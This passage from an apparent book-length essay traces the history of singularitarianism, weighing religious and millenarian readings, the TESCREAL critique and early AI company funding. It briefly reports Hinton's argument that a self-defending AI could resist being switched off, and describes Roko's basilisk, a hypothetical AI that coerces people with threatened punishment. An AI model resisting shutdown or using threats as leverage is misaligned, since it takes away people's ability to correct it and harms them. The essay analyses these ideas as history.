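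The anthropologist Beth Singler attended a two-day transhumanist conference of about sixty people at a British university and read discussions on LessWrong without joining in. At the conference, she suggested to a group of newcomers and their guide that the organisers' search for an ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about a deity, and met with a strong denial. She treated the conference as a case of hope and LessWrong as a case of despair. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise her as arguing that anxiety is at the root of both. She thought these people borrowed religious patterns, perhaps without noticing, but she did not claim that they had a secret faith. She also thought that their prophecies, like older ones, were calls to act.

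James Hughes, a sociologist and leading transhumanist, argued that people who expect a ruined world to give way to a perfect one misjudge catastrophic risks and respond to them badly. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, compares medieval French peasants, Chinese rebels, revolutionary socialists and fascists, who all had this expectation. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) lists the four faults he warned against: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism, the belief that a chosen few will save everyone. Hughes thought people could correct for these faults and still use the energy the expectation gave them, which would be odd advice if the dangers they worried about were imaginary.

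Hughes was less gentle about the Singularity Institute. In 2012, he recalled that his chapter had classed it as the "messianic" version of the movement and had called its attempt to build a machine that would protect humanity from other machines "a form of magical thinking". He was not a neutral observer, and in the same article he complains that libertarians and Singularitarians had pushed his own side, the left, off the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2009. Still, "magical thinking" is a reasonable description of the plan from 2000, in which an AI with a small laboratory in the basement would solve everything in a few days, though a poor one of someone who says he does not know how to build the machine safely and must find out first.

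### The rule against mysticism

The Singularitarians had anticipated the charge, and under their principle of *Ultratechnology* the singularity was already a natural event. According to Yudkowsky, a member who also expected Armageddon could say that the singularity would trigger it, but had to keep the two terms separate. Anyone who really sought Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist. Yudkowsky expected publicity to attract "a lot of loonies" who would break this rule, and he wanted other Singularitarians to regard them as posers.

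He admitted that he was trying to keep the word clean, and a rule about vocabulary cannot show that the feelings behind it are new. The principles had more substance where they allowed for failure. Yudkowsky wrote that his hope of ending the world's suffering "can never be a promise", and he accepted that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people. Someone who thinks that the machine may never be built, or may turn out badly, has to take an interest in the engineering and cannot just wait, as someone certain of salvation can.

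Hughes overlooked this when he wrote that most Singularitarians believed the singularity would arrive whatever people did. His description fits Worley's guide for newcomers and Kurzweil, who argued that his curves had continued uninterrupted through wars and depressions, but it does not fit the principles.

Some religious people easily held both beliefs, in the way Yudkowsky had allowed. The Mormon Transhumanist Association regards transhumanism as a fulfilment of Mormon prophecy and sets out the parallels with the singularity point by point. Religious transhumanists were a minority. Hughes reports a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which about a third of respondents had some kind of religion or spirituality, and more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention.

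### The marks of a millenarian movement

Scholars identify millenarian movements by specific criteria rather than by a general likeness. *Millenarism*, an encyclopedia article, defines them as movements that expect a salvation that is total, imminent, ultimate, this-worldly and collective. The historian Norman Cohn, who studied medieval sects, used nearly the same list but added that believers must consciously regard whatever brings about this salvation as supernatural.

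The early Singularitarians expected something *imminent*. The principles open with an imagined scene of the planet "a few years before the end", with a personal AI on every computer, and the plan set a deadline within the decade. Imminence describes the movement less well after Yudkowsky stopped predicting dates.

The change would also be *total*. Yudkowsky listed evils including child abuse, old age, poverty, stupidity and torture, and said he was working to stop all of them permanently. He also hoped for a life without end, which would make the change *ultimate*. He later feared that a superintelligence would kill everyone, which would also be a total change.

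The requirement to be *this-worldly* is easier to meet, since any forecast about machines is about this world. Scholars have also relaxed it. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), a dictionary entry from a British research centre, follows the scholar Catherine Wessinger in including movements that expect salvation in heaven.

Whether the Singularitarians expected a *collective* salvation depends on who belongs to the collective. Millenarian believers normally expect to enjoy the new world themselves, as the elect, and see history as a war between saints and satans. Hughes thought most Singularitarians had this kind of "Left Behind" expectation, that they and other well-connected technical people would merge with the machines while the rest missed out. The principle of *Globalism* ruled out saving only a select group. Yudkowsky thought a person's ideology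 would make no more difference to a superintelligence than to "a tidal wave washing across a pond", so the machine would save or kill sceptics along with everyone else. The Singularitarians did think they were special as the people who would bring the event about, and to that extent Hughes's word "messianic" is fair.

The last mark is *more-than-human agency*. A superintelligence would be more than human, but it fails Cohn's test because the Singularitarians consciously regarded it as natural. CenSAMM's wider definition covers secular movements and can include Nazism, strands of Marxism, and groups that await help from aliens. The Singularitarians of 2000 easily meet that definition, but this cannot establish that they had a religion, because the definition also covers some Marxists.

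*Millenarism* mentions another trait that is more awkward for them. Millenarian movements are always vague about how the new order will come, because they leave that to God. Yudkowsky's plan was specific about programming languages, donors and rented supercomputers, but he relied on the AI to work out the rest after it overtook its makers, so his account became vague at the point where a believer would bring in God.

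The Singularitarians' conduct fits the pattern less well than their early documents do. Many millenarian groups hold ecstatic rituals, deliberately break taboos, give up their jobs or take up arms, whereas the Singularitarians mostly wrote long messages to one another. Hughes was puzzled that people who expected an apocalypse had done so little beyond giving "a couple of dollars" to research on friendly AI. However, *Millenarism* allows for a minority of movements that express their fervour through strict self-discipline, and the community's training in rationality might count as such discipline. Yudkowsky denied having any authority and promised that if he was a fanatic, he would at least not be a stupid one, but he had the influence of a charismatic leader.

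### When the target dates passed

The plan's target years, 2005 and 2010, both passed without a superintelligence, and without the nanotechnological war that it was supposed to prevent.

According to *Millenarism*, a movement that names a date attracts followers and prepares its own downfall. When the date passes, the movement may break up, go into hiding and revive later, or move the event to a more distant future and settle down as an institution. In America, the followers of William Miller waited for Christ on 22 October 1844. Most gave up afterwards, but the Seventh-day Adventists grew out of those who remained. In 1956, the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues reported a different outcome in a small group they had observed, which expected a great flood in December 1954. They wrote that when no flood came, its members began to look for converts. Later researchers have disputed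 the accuracy of their account.

The Singularitarians had no comparable crisis, because their dates were deadlines for a project that Yudkowsky had abandoned by about 2003. Nobody at the Institute was waiting for the end in 2005, and the Institute held its annual conference in 2010.

A critic could answer that this broadly resembles the third outcome, in which a movement postpones its great event and becomes an institution. The order of events differs, however, because Yudkowsky changed his mind years before the second deadline, for a reason unrelated to any failed prediction. Believers who postpone the end usually do so to preserve their hope, whereas he had become much less hopeful. The critic has a stronger case about what came next. The community's belief became harder to refute, since a forecast without a date cannot fail in any particular year. Vinge's forecast is easier to refute because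 its deadline is 2030.

### Roko's basilisk

Hughes found a defence of the movement on Wikipedia, presumably by a Singularitarian, that listed its differences from the Rapture. One of them was "no revenge against non-believers". In July 2010, however, a LessWrong member called Roko had suggested that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help create it.

Roko's argument began with a benevolent superintelligence that would want people to have built it sooner, because people die each day it is delayed. If people today can predict that it will punish those who knew about it and did not help, some of them may help to avoid punishment. The machine might therefore have a reason to punish those who did not, perhaps by punishing simulated copies of people who had long been dead. Only those who had heard the argument would be in danger, so people called it Roko's basilisk,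 after a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

The argument has an obvious weakness, because punishing people after the machine exists cannot make it exist any earlier. The threat can only work in advance, on people who are convinced the machine would carry it out, and the machine gains nothing by threatening people who would ignore it.

Yudkowsky banned discussion of the basilisk, and the ban made it famous. He wrote that the original post had psychologically damaged at least some readers, and that this was reason enough to remove it even if, as he hoped, none of it was true. Some members said they had heard the same idea in Sunday school. Others compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelievers have so much to lose if they are wrong. Outsiders suspected a scheme to frighten people into giving money to the Institute.

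The basilisk does resemble hell, and it frightened some readers who had trained themselves to follow an argument wherever it led. But it was one member's idea, and the community's founder condemned it. A group that wanted to raise money from the idea would hardly have banned people from mentioning it. It is also hard to tell from the episode how many members believed the argument, partly because the ban silenced both those who thought it was silly and those who feared it.

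### Whether the likeness counts against the belief

Some critics draw a conclusion about the danger directly from the movement's resemblance to end-times religion. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes a six-stage pattern: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot fits fears about superintelligence to this pattern and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

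Yudkowsky had rejected the same inference when Horgan called the singularity an escapist fantasy, and a small calculation shows what is wrong with it. Suppose a careful person puts the chance of a serious danger from AI at 10 per cent, before learning that a movement exists to warn of it. Suppose also that old religious habits would have given such a movement a 50 per cent chance of appearing, whether or not the danger was real. Then the probability of the danger, given that the movement exists, is

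(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1

which is where the person started. The likeness to religion is a good reason to ignore how confident the believers are. It is no reason to go below 10 per cent, and the person still has to examine the arguments.

The critics have a better argument in the failure of past predictions. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 occasions on which someone announced the end of the world. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, considers the same objection, that no apocalyptic vision has ever come true, and notes that Kurzweil and Moravec reply by pointing to what technology has achieved. So many failures should make anyone cautious about the next such prediction. They are weaker evidence about extinction, however, because no one would have survived to record a correct prediction.

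Most of the prophets on such a list relied on scripture, and nobody can check in advance whether Christ is about to return. But researchers can partly test Good's mechanism by measuring how much AI speeds up the work of improving AI, and whether each further improvement becomes easier or harder to find. They can also test whether AI systems pursue goals that their designers did not intend. The results could count against the theory. No experiment can safely reproduce the whole event, though, so some of the argument will remain speculative until any evidence would come too late to be useful.

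*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, offers a fairer version of the religious critique. It compares the philosopher Toby Ord's claims about AI with those of some evangelicals and of climate scientists, and concludes that Ord's are more like the evangelicals'. But it also says that people can discuss the danger without the religious story, and that AI poses a very real risk to humanity.

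### An apocalypse without a heaven

The community's later beliefs differ from a religion of salvation most plainly in being so bleak. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci says the ancient apocalypses appealed to people because God was promising a new world. They encouraged people who were suffering. Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book, warn readers of their own deaths, which is hard to dismiss as wishful thinking.

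The critics answer that a belief can be apocalyptic without promising a heaven. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* includes both the golden age and the destruction of the human race in its definition, and treats the pessimistic version as a form of apocalyptic thinking. A prophet of doom may find little comfort in his message, but it still gives him a mission and a central place in history. Some promise of heaven also remains. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of a book by the science writer Adam Becker, reports that Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality.

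Thelot's six stages do not capture this later view. In them, the disaster comes before the utopia and is necessary for it, whereas Yudkowsky sees extinction and utopia as alternatives. He therefore lacks the reason to welcome disaster that someone would have if they believed it led to paradise.

Wessinger's category of *avertive* millennialism fits much better. Members of such movements believe that a great catastrophe is coming but that people can escape it if they respond in the right way. Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, finds the same pattern in present-day responses to both AI and climate change. The catastrophe appears inevitable yet avoidable, which gives people a reason to judge present conduct, take political action and spend money. This describes the AI safety community since about 2003 well, and is probably the strongest form of the religious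 reading.

The term "avertive millennialism" also fits the campaign to save the ozone layer. A few chemists warned in the 1970s that gases from refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. They called for people to change their ways, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out. Anyone who wanted to know whether to believe the warning still had to look at the chemistry.

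## The case that the idea drives the race to build AI

The people who warn about the dangers of AI and the people who build it have often come from the same small circle. Some critics attribute this to a shared ideology that includes singularitarianism. They think this ideology is the reason companies set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

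This fourth reading is a causal claim, so it needs different evidence from the religious one. A belief can resemble an end-times religion without affecting the world, but a critic who says the belief drives an industry has to show that the industry would have looked different without it.

### Seven movements in one acronym

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym, which Torres coined, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, roughly in order of appearance. Cosmism here refers mostly to a 2010 manifesto by Ben Goertzel, who looked forward to uploaded minds and the engineering of space and time. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, using evidence and calculation. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions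 on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Torres took part in the movement for about a decade before turning against it. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle and the next three movements as variations on it. Rationalism then taught people to think well enough to bring about the posthuman future, effective altruism applied the same methods to ethics, and longtermism grew out of effective altruism in the early 2010s. Torres compares the result to suburban sprawl, in which one town runs into the next without a clear border.

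Anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies counts as a "TESCREAList". This test is so loose that someone who gives to malaria charities on the advice of effective altruists and enjoys reading LessWrong would pass it without having any opinion about posthumans.

The full argument has more steps than the acronym suggests. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets them out roughly as follows:

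1. Francis Galton and his followers tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. This was the first wave of eugenics.
2. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism belongs to this wave.
3. The other six movements grew out of transhumanism, and many of the same people belong to several of them.
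4. All seven offer both a utopia and an apocalypse, and AGI decides which of them arrives.
5. The old discriminatory attitudes survive in these communities, particularly in their preoccupation with IQ.
6. Billionaires who hold such views, or at least like this picture of the future, have paid for much of the effort to build AGI.
7. The race to build AGI therefore continues the eugenic project, and it harms people who are alive now.

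Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on who funded what, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. This method is a sensible way to find out whether people knew one another and said similar things, but a poor way to find out why a company exists, because it starts with people who fit the pattern. To isolate the effect of the ideology, they would also have needed to check whether AI researchers and investors who had never come across it behaved differently.

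Gebru and Torres's objection to the AI systems themselves is easier to defend. A system that is supposed to do any task has no defined job, so engineers cannot test it for safety as they would test a bridge or a drug. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a stated purpose instead. This engineering argument does not depend on any connection to Galton's eugenics.

Torres has made a weaker and a stronger version of the causal claim. In the Truthdig article, Torres writes that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive" and treats the ideology as the other, equally important part of the explanation. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres writes that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia" and presents the ideology as its root cause. The weaker version allows that the race might now continue even if every believer resigned.

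### Three futures that do not fit together

Three years before Gebru and Torres published, Apolline Taillandier studied much of the same history in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021) and found it less unified. She took her title from Yudkowsky's early web essay. Using mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards, she examined three projects: cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence.

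She distinguished three posthuman futures, which she called Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. She also found three liberal ideas about what moves history, which seem to match the futures in that order: the unlimited liberty of individuals who remake themselves with technology, the power of markets to organize knowledge, and the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. If so, a person who arranges to have his body frozen would be a Promethean. The Extropians, who trusted free markets more than governments, would expect a spontaneous future, and somebody who adds up the welfare of everyone who may ever live would have a scalar one.

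Taillandier thought these ideas partly conflicted, and they do so in practice. A libertarian who trusts the market would reject Yudkowsky's 2000 plan for one group to build a single machine that would settle everything, and would object even more to the worldwide treaty he wants now. She also placed the movement in a different tradition, post-war liberalism, which was in crisis and being rebuilt at the time. She read transhumanist stories as attempts to imagine unprecedented change in that tradition's terms. Eugenics may still be among the movement's origins, but liberalism more easily explains why its members talk so much about individual choice.

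### Which links are on record

The link to eugenics starts with Julian Huxley, a biologist who wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself" and named this belief transhumanism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the Gebru and Torres paper, notes that he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. This does not show that the Extropians got their aims from him thirty years later. The worst thing the first wave of eugenics did was to have governments decide who could have children, as California did through a forced sterilization programme that ran from 1909 to 1979. The Extropians wanted to get rid of governments, so they are unlikely to have inherited that part of eugenics.

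Torres answers that transhumanism is "liberal eugenics", which leaves the choice to individuals but still ranks people. There is some evidence for this. Torres found a 1996 email to the Extropians' list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologized in 2023, though Torres thought he had not withdrawn the claim itself. Bostrom has also listed higher birth rates among less intelligent people as a possible danger to humanity. A former effective altruist reported that leaders had tested a scoring system that took points off members with an IQ below 120. These examples show that some prominent people held or tolerated such attitudes, but not how common the attitudes were among thousands of members, let alone that anyone builds AI because of them.

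Gebru also finds a link in the name AGI. In a notice for one of her talks, UC Davis School of Law summarizes her view that the people who "christened" AGI wanted to replace humans with a superior race of "transhuman AGI". Goertzel did use that phrase, and in 2007 he co-edited the first book on AGI, a term Shane Legg had suggested. But people who later adopt a name need not share the hopes of those who first used it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic rather than racial terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

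| Claimed link | On record | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Eugenics to transhumanism | Huxley named the idea and led the Eugenics Society | The Extropians took their aims from him |
| Extropians to Singularitarians | Yudkowsky recruited on their list and reused their principles | Very little |
| Singularitarians to the rationality community | Yudkowsky helped to start both | Readers who accepted the second also accepted the first |
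| The bundle to the AI companies | Investors and founders moved in the same circles | They paid for the sake of a posthuman future, and nobody else would have |

Someone looking for a network of influence can also easily read more into the funding records than they support. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects, gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation whose director advises Musk's company xAI, but Globaia's list of payments seems to show the money going to xAI itself. Globaia also names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among DeepMind's early backers, but his fund joined only in the second and third rounds of investment and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

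### Shared premises without a shared creed

Ozy Brennan, who thinks the concept has some value, gives the most useful reply to Torres in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying it causes deaths. They can only have this argument because they both believe that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is one of the technologies that will determine it, and that our descendants should spread among the stars. Outsiders often miss these shared assumptions, and the acronym TESCREAL can help them notice.

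Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist, for example, can easily come to worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan draws an analogy with explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would be struck by how much Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as voting, free criticism of rulers and equal laws, which could together be called "liberal democracy". It would still be a mistake to blame the Democrats for a Republican budget on the grounds that both parties believe in elections.

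Andreessen is an awkward case for both of them. He once called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, apparently accepting the label, though perhaps as a joke. But in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, an interview by Tim Ferriss, Mallaby says Andreessen mocks people who expect a singularity and compares them to Christians who await the Messiah. If so, one of the people Torres most often cites rejects singularitarianism, the S in the acronym.

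Torres sees the strongest common motive in longtermism, because of the enormous numbers it involves. In one of Bostrom's calculations, there is a 1 per cent chance that the future could contain 10⁵² digital lives. Suppose somebody then reduces the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Any present suffering looks trivial next to a number like that, and Torres fears that people who believe it will use any means to achieve their goals. Brennan replies that philosophers mostly treat such results as paradoxes to escape. People who worry about AI don't usually rely on tiny probabilities, because they generally expect powerful AI well before 2100.

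The ordinary case for concern about human extinction rests only on people alive today. There are about eight billion of them, so an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million on average, which is reason enough to take it. We therefore cannot conclude that somebody at an AI company has accepted longtermism just because they say they are worried about extinction.

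Longtermism also gives people surprisingly little reason to hurry. Suppose humanity could last another billion years. Delaying AGI by a year then costs about a billionth of the future, whereas reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. The reduction is worth a delay of

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years

Bostrom reached much the same figure in *Astronomical Waste*, the 2003 paper in which he first estimated how many people the future could hold. Someone who took this seriously would want AGI built safely and would care little about when. People in a hurry usually have other reasons. In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to save people alive at the time, and a company may want to beat its competitors.

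Longtermism can lead to a race if people who are sure that somebody careless will soon build the machine decide that they had better build it first. Vinge described this logic in 1993, when he argued that a ban would only let someone else win. Fear of AI then becomes a reason to build it, and several people with the same fear can end up racing one another. I think this explains how the idea could drive a race better than the promise of paradise does.

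### One minute with Peter Thiel

The best evidence that the idea influenced investment concerns DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. Mallaby traces its founding to a talk that Shane Legg gave in 2009. Legg explained that algorithms, data and computers were all improving, predicted superintelligence for about 2030, and said the machines might threaten people. When somebody in the audience asked how to stop this, he giggled. Mallaby thinks people laugh at annihilation because it is too absurd to contemplate. Legg already knew the Singularity Institute's arguments well because he had disputed them in the comments on Yudkowsky's posts the year before.

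Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 and needed an investor. The magazine article *DeepMind and Google* reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit because Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it, would be there. He spoke at the August 2010 summit, and the article calls his lecture "an alibi" for the meeting with Thiel. *Demis Hassabis*, a page for DeepMind's podcast, lists the talk as "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". Hassabis told the audience that the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep, and that AI researchers should copy this. A small logo on his first slide was the company's first public appearance.

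Hassabis expected to have about a minute with Thiel at a party in Thiel's house, where nearly everyone had something to sell. So he talked about chess, which Thiel also played. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), he said the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor.

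This link is well documented and uncomfortable for the Institute. By 2010, Yudkowsky had spent years warning people not to build a powerful AI before they knew how to make it safe. A company that intended to build one then met its future investor through his organisation's conference.

It is less clear that anyone in the story acted out of faith in the singularity. Hassabis went to the Summit because a rich man would be there. He told Mallaby that his own motive was to understand nature, which would bring him closer to what he would call God. He reads scientific papers from ten at night until four in the morning, and feels that reality is "screaming at me" to understand it. Geraci would find plenty to discuss in that, but a physicist could have said the same a century ago without any idea of a singularity. Legg is the better example of a founder who took his direction from the idea of an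 intelligence explosion.

### Whether the companies would have existed anyway

In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. Altman said that Yudkowsky got many people in the field interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

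Altman was there when OpenAI began, so his testimony is some evidence. But he was also teasing Yudkowsky, his best-known opponent. Yudkowsky wants to shut down the AI industry, so crediting him with creating it was a good way to annoy him, and Altman had no reason to be exact about how much credit Yudkowsky deserved.

Members of the rationality community have argued about this. One wrote that, by Yudkowsky's own standards, his efforts had made the situation dramatically worse, because they had mainly interested people in AI and helped create DeepMind and OpenAI. Another thought the outcome was better than they had expected ten years earlier, when AGI seemed likely to come from finance or a large technology company with no interest in safety. Both assumed that Yudkowsky's influence had been large, and neither could say what would have happened without it.

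Nobody can test how long a company like DeepMind would have waited for a backer without the singularity circle, but the expected wait depends on its chance of finding one in any given year. If that chance was *p*, the average wait would have been 1/*p* years, which is ten years if *p* is 10 per cent and two years if *p* is 50 per cent.

In 2010, *p* was probably low. Hardly anybody was working on general AI, and most people who had heard of it thought it was a dead end. Before Thiel, the closest Hassabis had come to finding a real investor was the financier David Gammon, who told Mallaby that there was "a deeply religious aspect to AGI". Investors with unusual motives mattered a great deal because people with ordinary motives had little reason to invest.

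In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a large neural network. Their success owed nothing to the Singularitarians, and it persuaded the biggest technology companies to spend heavily on AI. So if DeepMind had failed to find money in 2010, some company with similar aims would quite likely have found it within a few years.

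Later investments give mixed support to Torres's argument. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion when they announced OpenAI in 2015. Open Philanthropy added $30 million in 2017, or 3 per cent of that sum. By 2023, Microsoft's investment had reached a reported $10 billion. Microsoft had a commercial reason to invest that did not depend on beliefs about a posthuman future, since ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, fits the argument better. It raised $704 million within a year, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist.

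The idea therefore seems to have mattered most when the companies were young and few other people wanted to fund them. It probably also influenced their stated goals. Many businesses would have used neural networks to recognize faces or sell advertisements anyway, but in 2010 it took people who already believed in general machine intelligence to make it a company's stated goal. Gebru and Torres are more convincing on how AGI became the goal than on why so much money is now invested in it.

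### The word comes back

For about a decade after the Institute sold its name, people who wanted to be taken seriously about AI avoided the word "singularity". The heads of the AI companies have since brought it back.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and the takeoff had started, but that daily life had hardly changed. He thought people would quickly get used to each new wonder, and that progress that looked vertical from a distance would feel smooth to those living through it. He expected AI systems that could reach new insights to arrive in 2026, and robots that could do useful work in the world to arrive in 2027.

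Altman used the event horizon differently from Vinge. Vinge chose the image because nobody can see past one, but Altman claimed to be past it and forecast the next two years. The smooth curve is Kurzweil's idea. Altman also wrote that AI was already helping researchers make better AI, and he called this a larval form of recursive self-improvement, which is the loop Good described. Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 that people mixed the three schools, and Altman combined all of them in a few pages.

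Hassabis was more cautious. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June that he expected people to realize, ten years from now, that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that the singularity itself had yet to happen. He also said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took a century, AGI would bring ten times as much change in a decade, which is a hundred times the rate. That would be overwhelming to live through, but the rate is still finite and does not require a machine that improves itself.

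The AI Corner reports that Hassabis gives AGI roughly even odds of arriving by 2030, the year his co-founder Legg named in 2009 for superintelligence. At Stanford, Hassabis also worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for regulation that could keep pace with them.

By July 2026, Musk and Altman were both saying that the singularity had arrived. Whether they were right depends on which singularity they meant. Accelerating change never arrives at a particular moment, because an exponential curve looks much the same at every point. If the world had crossed Vinge's event horizon, informed people could no longer plan, yet AI companies still order chips and data centres years ahead. The claim is easiest to test for Good's intelligence explosion, because researchers can measure how much AI contributes to AI research.

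People who use the word now also have something to gain from it. In 2012, an AI researcher dismissed the Institute because of the word "singularity", without reading its summary. A company head who uses it in 2026 is telling investors that his product may be the most important in history. His use of the word is weak evidence for the fourth reading, because a slogan can't have caused success that came before people adopted it.

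### Who inherited the idea

The people building AI have the better claim to be carrying out the plan of 2000. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began as small groups that wanted to build a general AI with money from wealthy people. Unlike the project it described, they came to rely on investors who expected a profit, and much of their code became private, as Yudkowsky had feared.

The people who warn about AI inherited what Yudkowsky learned after he gave up the plan. Torres thinks this makes little difference, because the two camps disagree only about how dangerous it is to pursue the future they both want. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres on effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want to build AI as fast as possible. Torres writes that the two groups' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

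This characterization is fair to Yudkowsky, who still wanted humanity to reach the stars. When someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to rebuild the population, because that would leave "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres also cites his support for a treaty enforced by military strikes, even at some risk of nuclear war, as a sign of how far believers will go. Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research but does not explain how anyone would enforce it.

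The description is a poor fit for other people who warn about AI. Hinton, for example, gave Mallaby a reason for concern that doesn't involve posthumans. People would be too slow to notice an attack on their AI by a Russian or Chinese one, so anyone who feared such an attack would tell their AI to watch for it and defend itself. That would give the AI a reason to survive, which may make it harder to switch off. You don't need to have heard of the Extropians to follow this argument, and Brennan and Globaia both point out that many people who build AI haven't.

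The two groups still overlap a great deal. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 that asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments, and founded xAI about three months later. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who like Hinton came to these worries from academic research on neural networks, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, which implies that more than a few such people worked there.

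Torres would expect this overlap, because people who share an ideology would work in the same places. But safety researchers also have an ordinary reason to join these companies, since the most powerful models are there and outsiders can't study them properly. Those who stay can argue that if they left, less careful people would do the work. Bengio has to persuade them that this is a bad reason to stay, although some of the founders started the companies for much the same reason.

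## Whether the singularity or the writing on rationality brought people in

Many people joined this community for essays on how to think, or for a Harry Potter story, and came across the argument about superintelligence afterwards. For them, the singularity may have been one interest of a group that had formed for other reasons. Torres's explanation assumes instead that people joined because they wanted the future the community described.

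If the singularity brought people in, most newcomers should already have cared about AI, and most members should have ranked it above other dangers. If the writing on rationality brought them in, newcomers should have had mixed views on AI or none, and their interest should have grown as they read. Both explanations could be partly true, because people may have read Yudkowsky's website for reasons other than his reason for starting it.

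### Why the Institute turned to rationality

Nearly everyone who joined in the first half of the 2000s must have come for the singularity, but there were few members. People who joined SL4 had to be comfortable with superintelligence already, and Joshua Fox found the Institute in 2005 by stumbling on its website.

Yudkowsky had treated rational thinking as a personal discipline since 2000, and he later made it a public project. In *And Say No More of It* (February 2009), he explained that he had spent years trying to launch a singularity movement directly, but "it just wasn't getting traction". He now planned to produce rationalists first and then try to recruit some of them.

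Rationality was easier to promote because many people already respected it, and the New Atheist movement had prepared an audience. Supporters could also promote it by writing to newspapers, handing out flyers or starting a magazine, whereas research on Friendly AI offered outsiders few ways to take part. Yudkowsky compared these supporters to a lawyer who works in a soup kitchen for an hour instead of donating an hour's pay, which would hire five people to do the same job. Volunteering is less efficient, but it keeps the lawyer involved and makes a real donation more likely later.

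Muehlhauser gave a blunter reason in the comments on *The Singularity Wars*. When the Institute wrote about technology, it did not find enough people who could think about the future "in non-crazy ways". So Yudkowsky built a community around good thinking. The Institute returned to AI once enough readers understood how complex human values are and how easily a machine could get them wrong. By this account, the essays on rationality provided both an audience and premises for the argument about AI, which makes the two routes into the community harder to separate.

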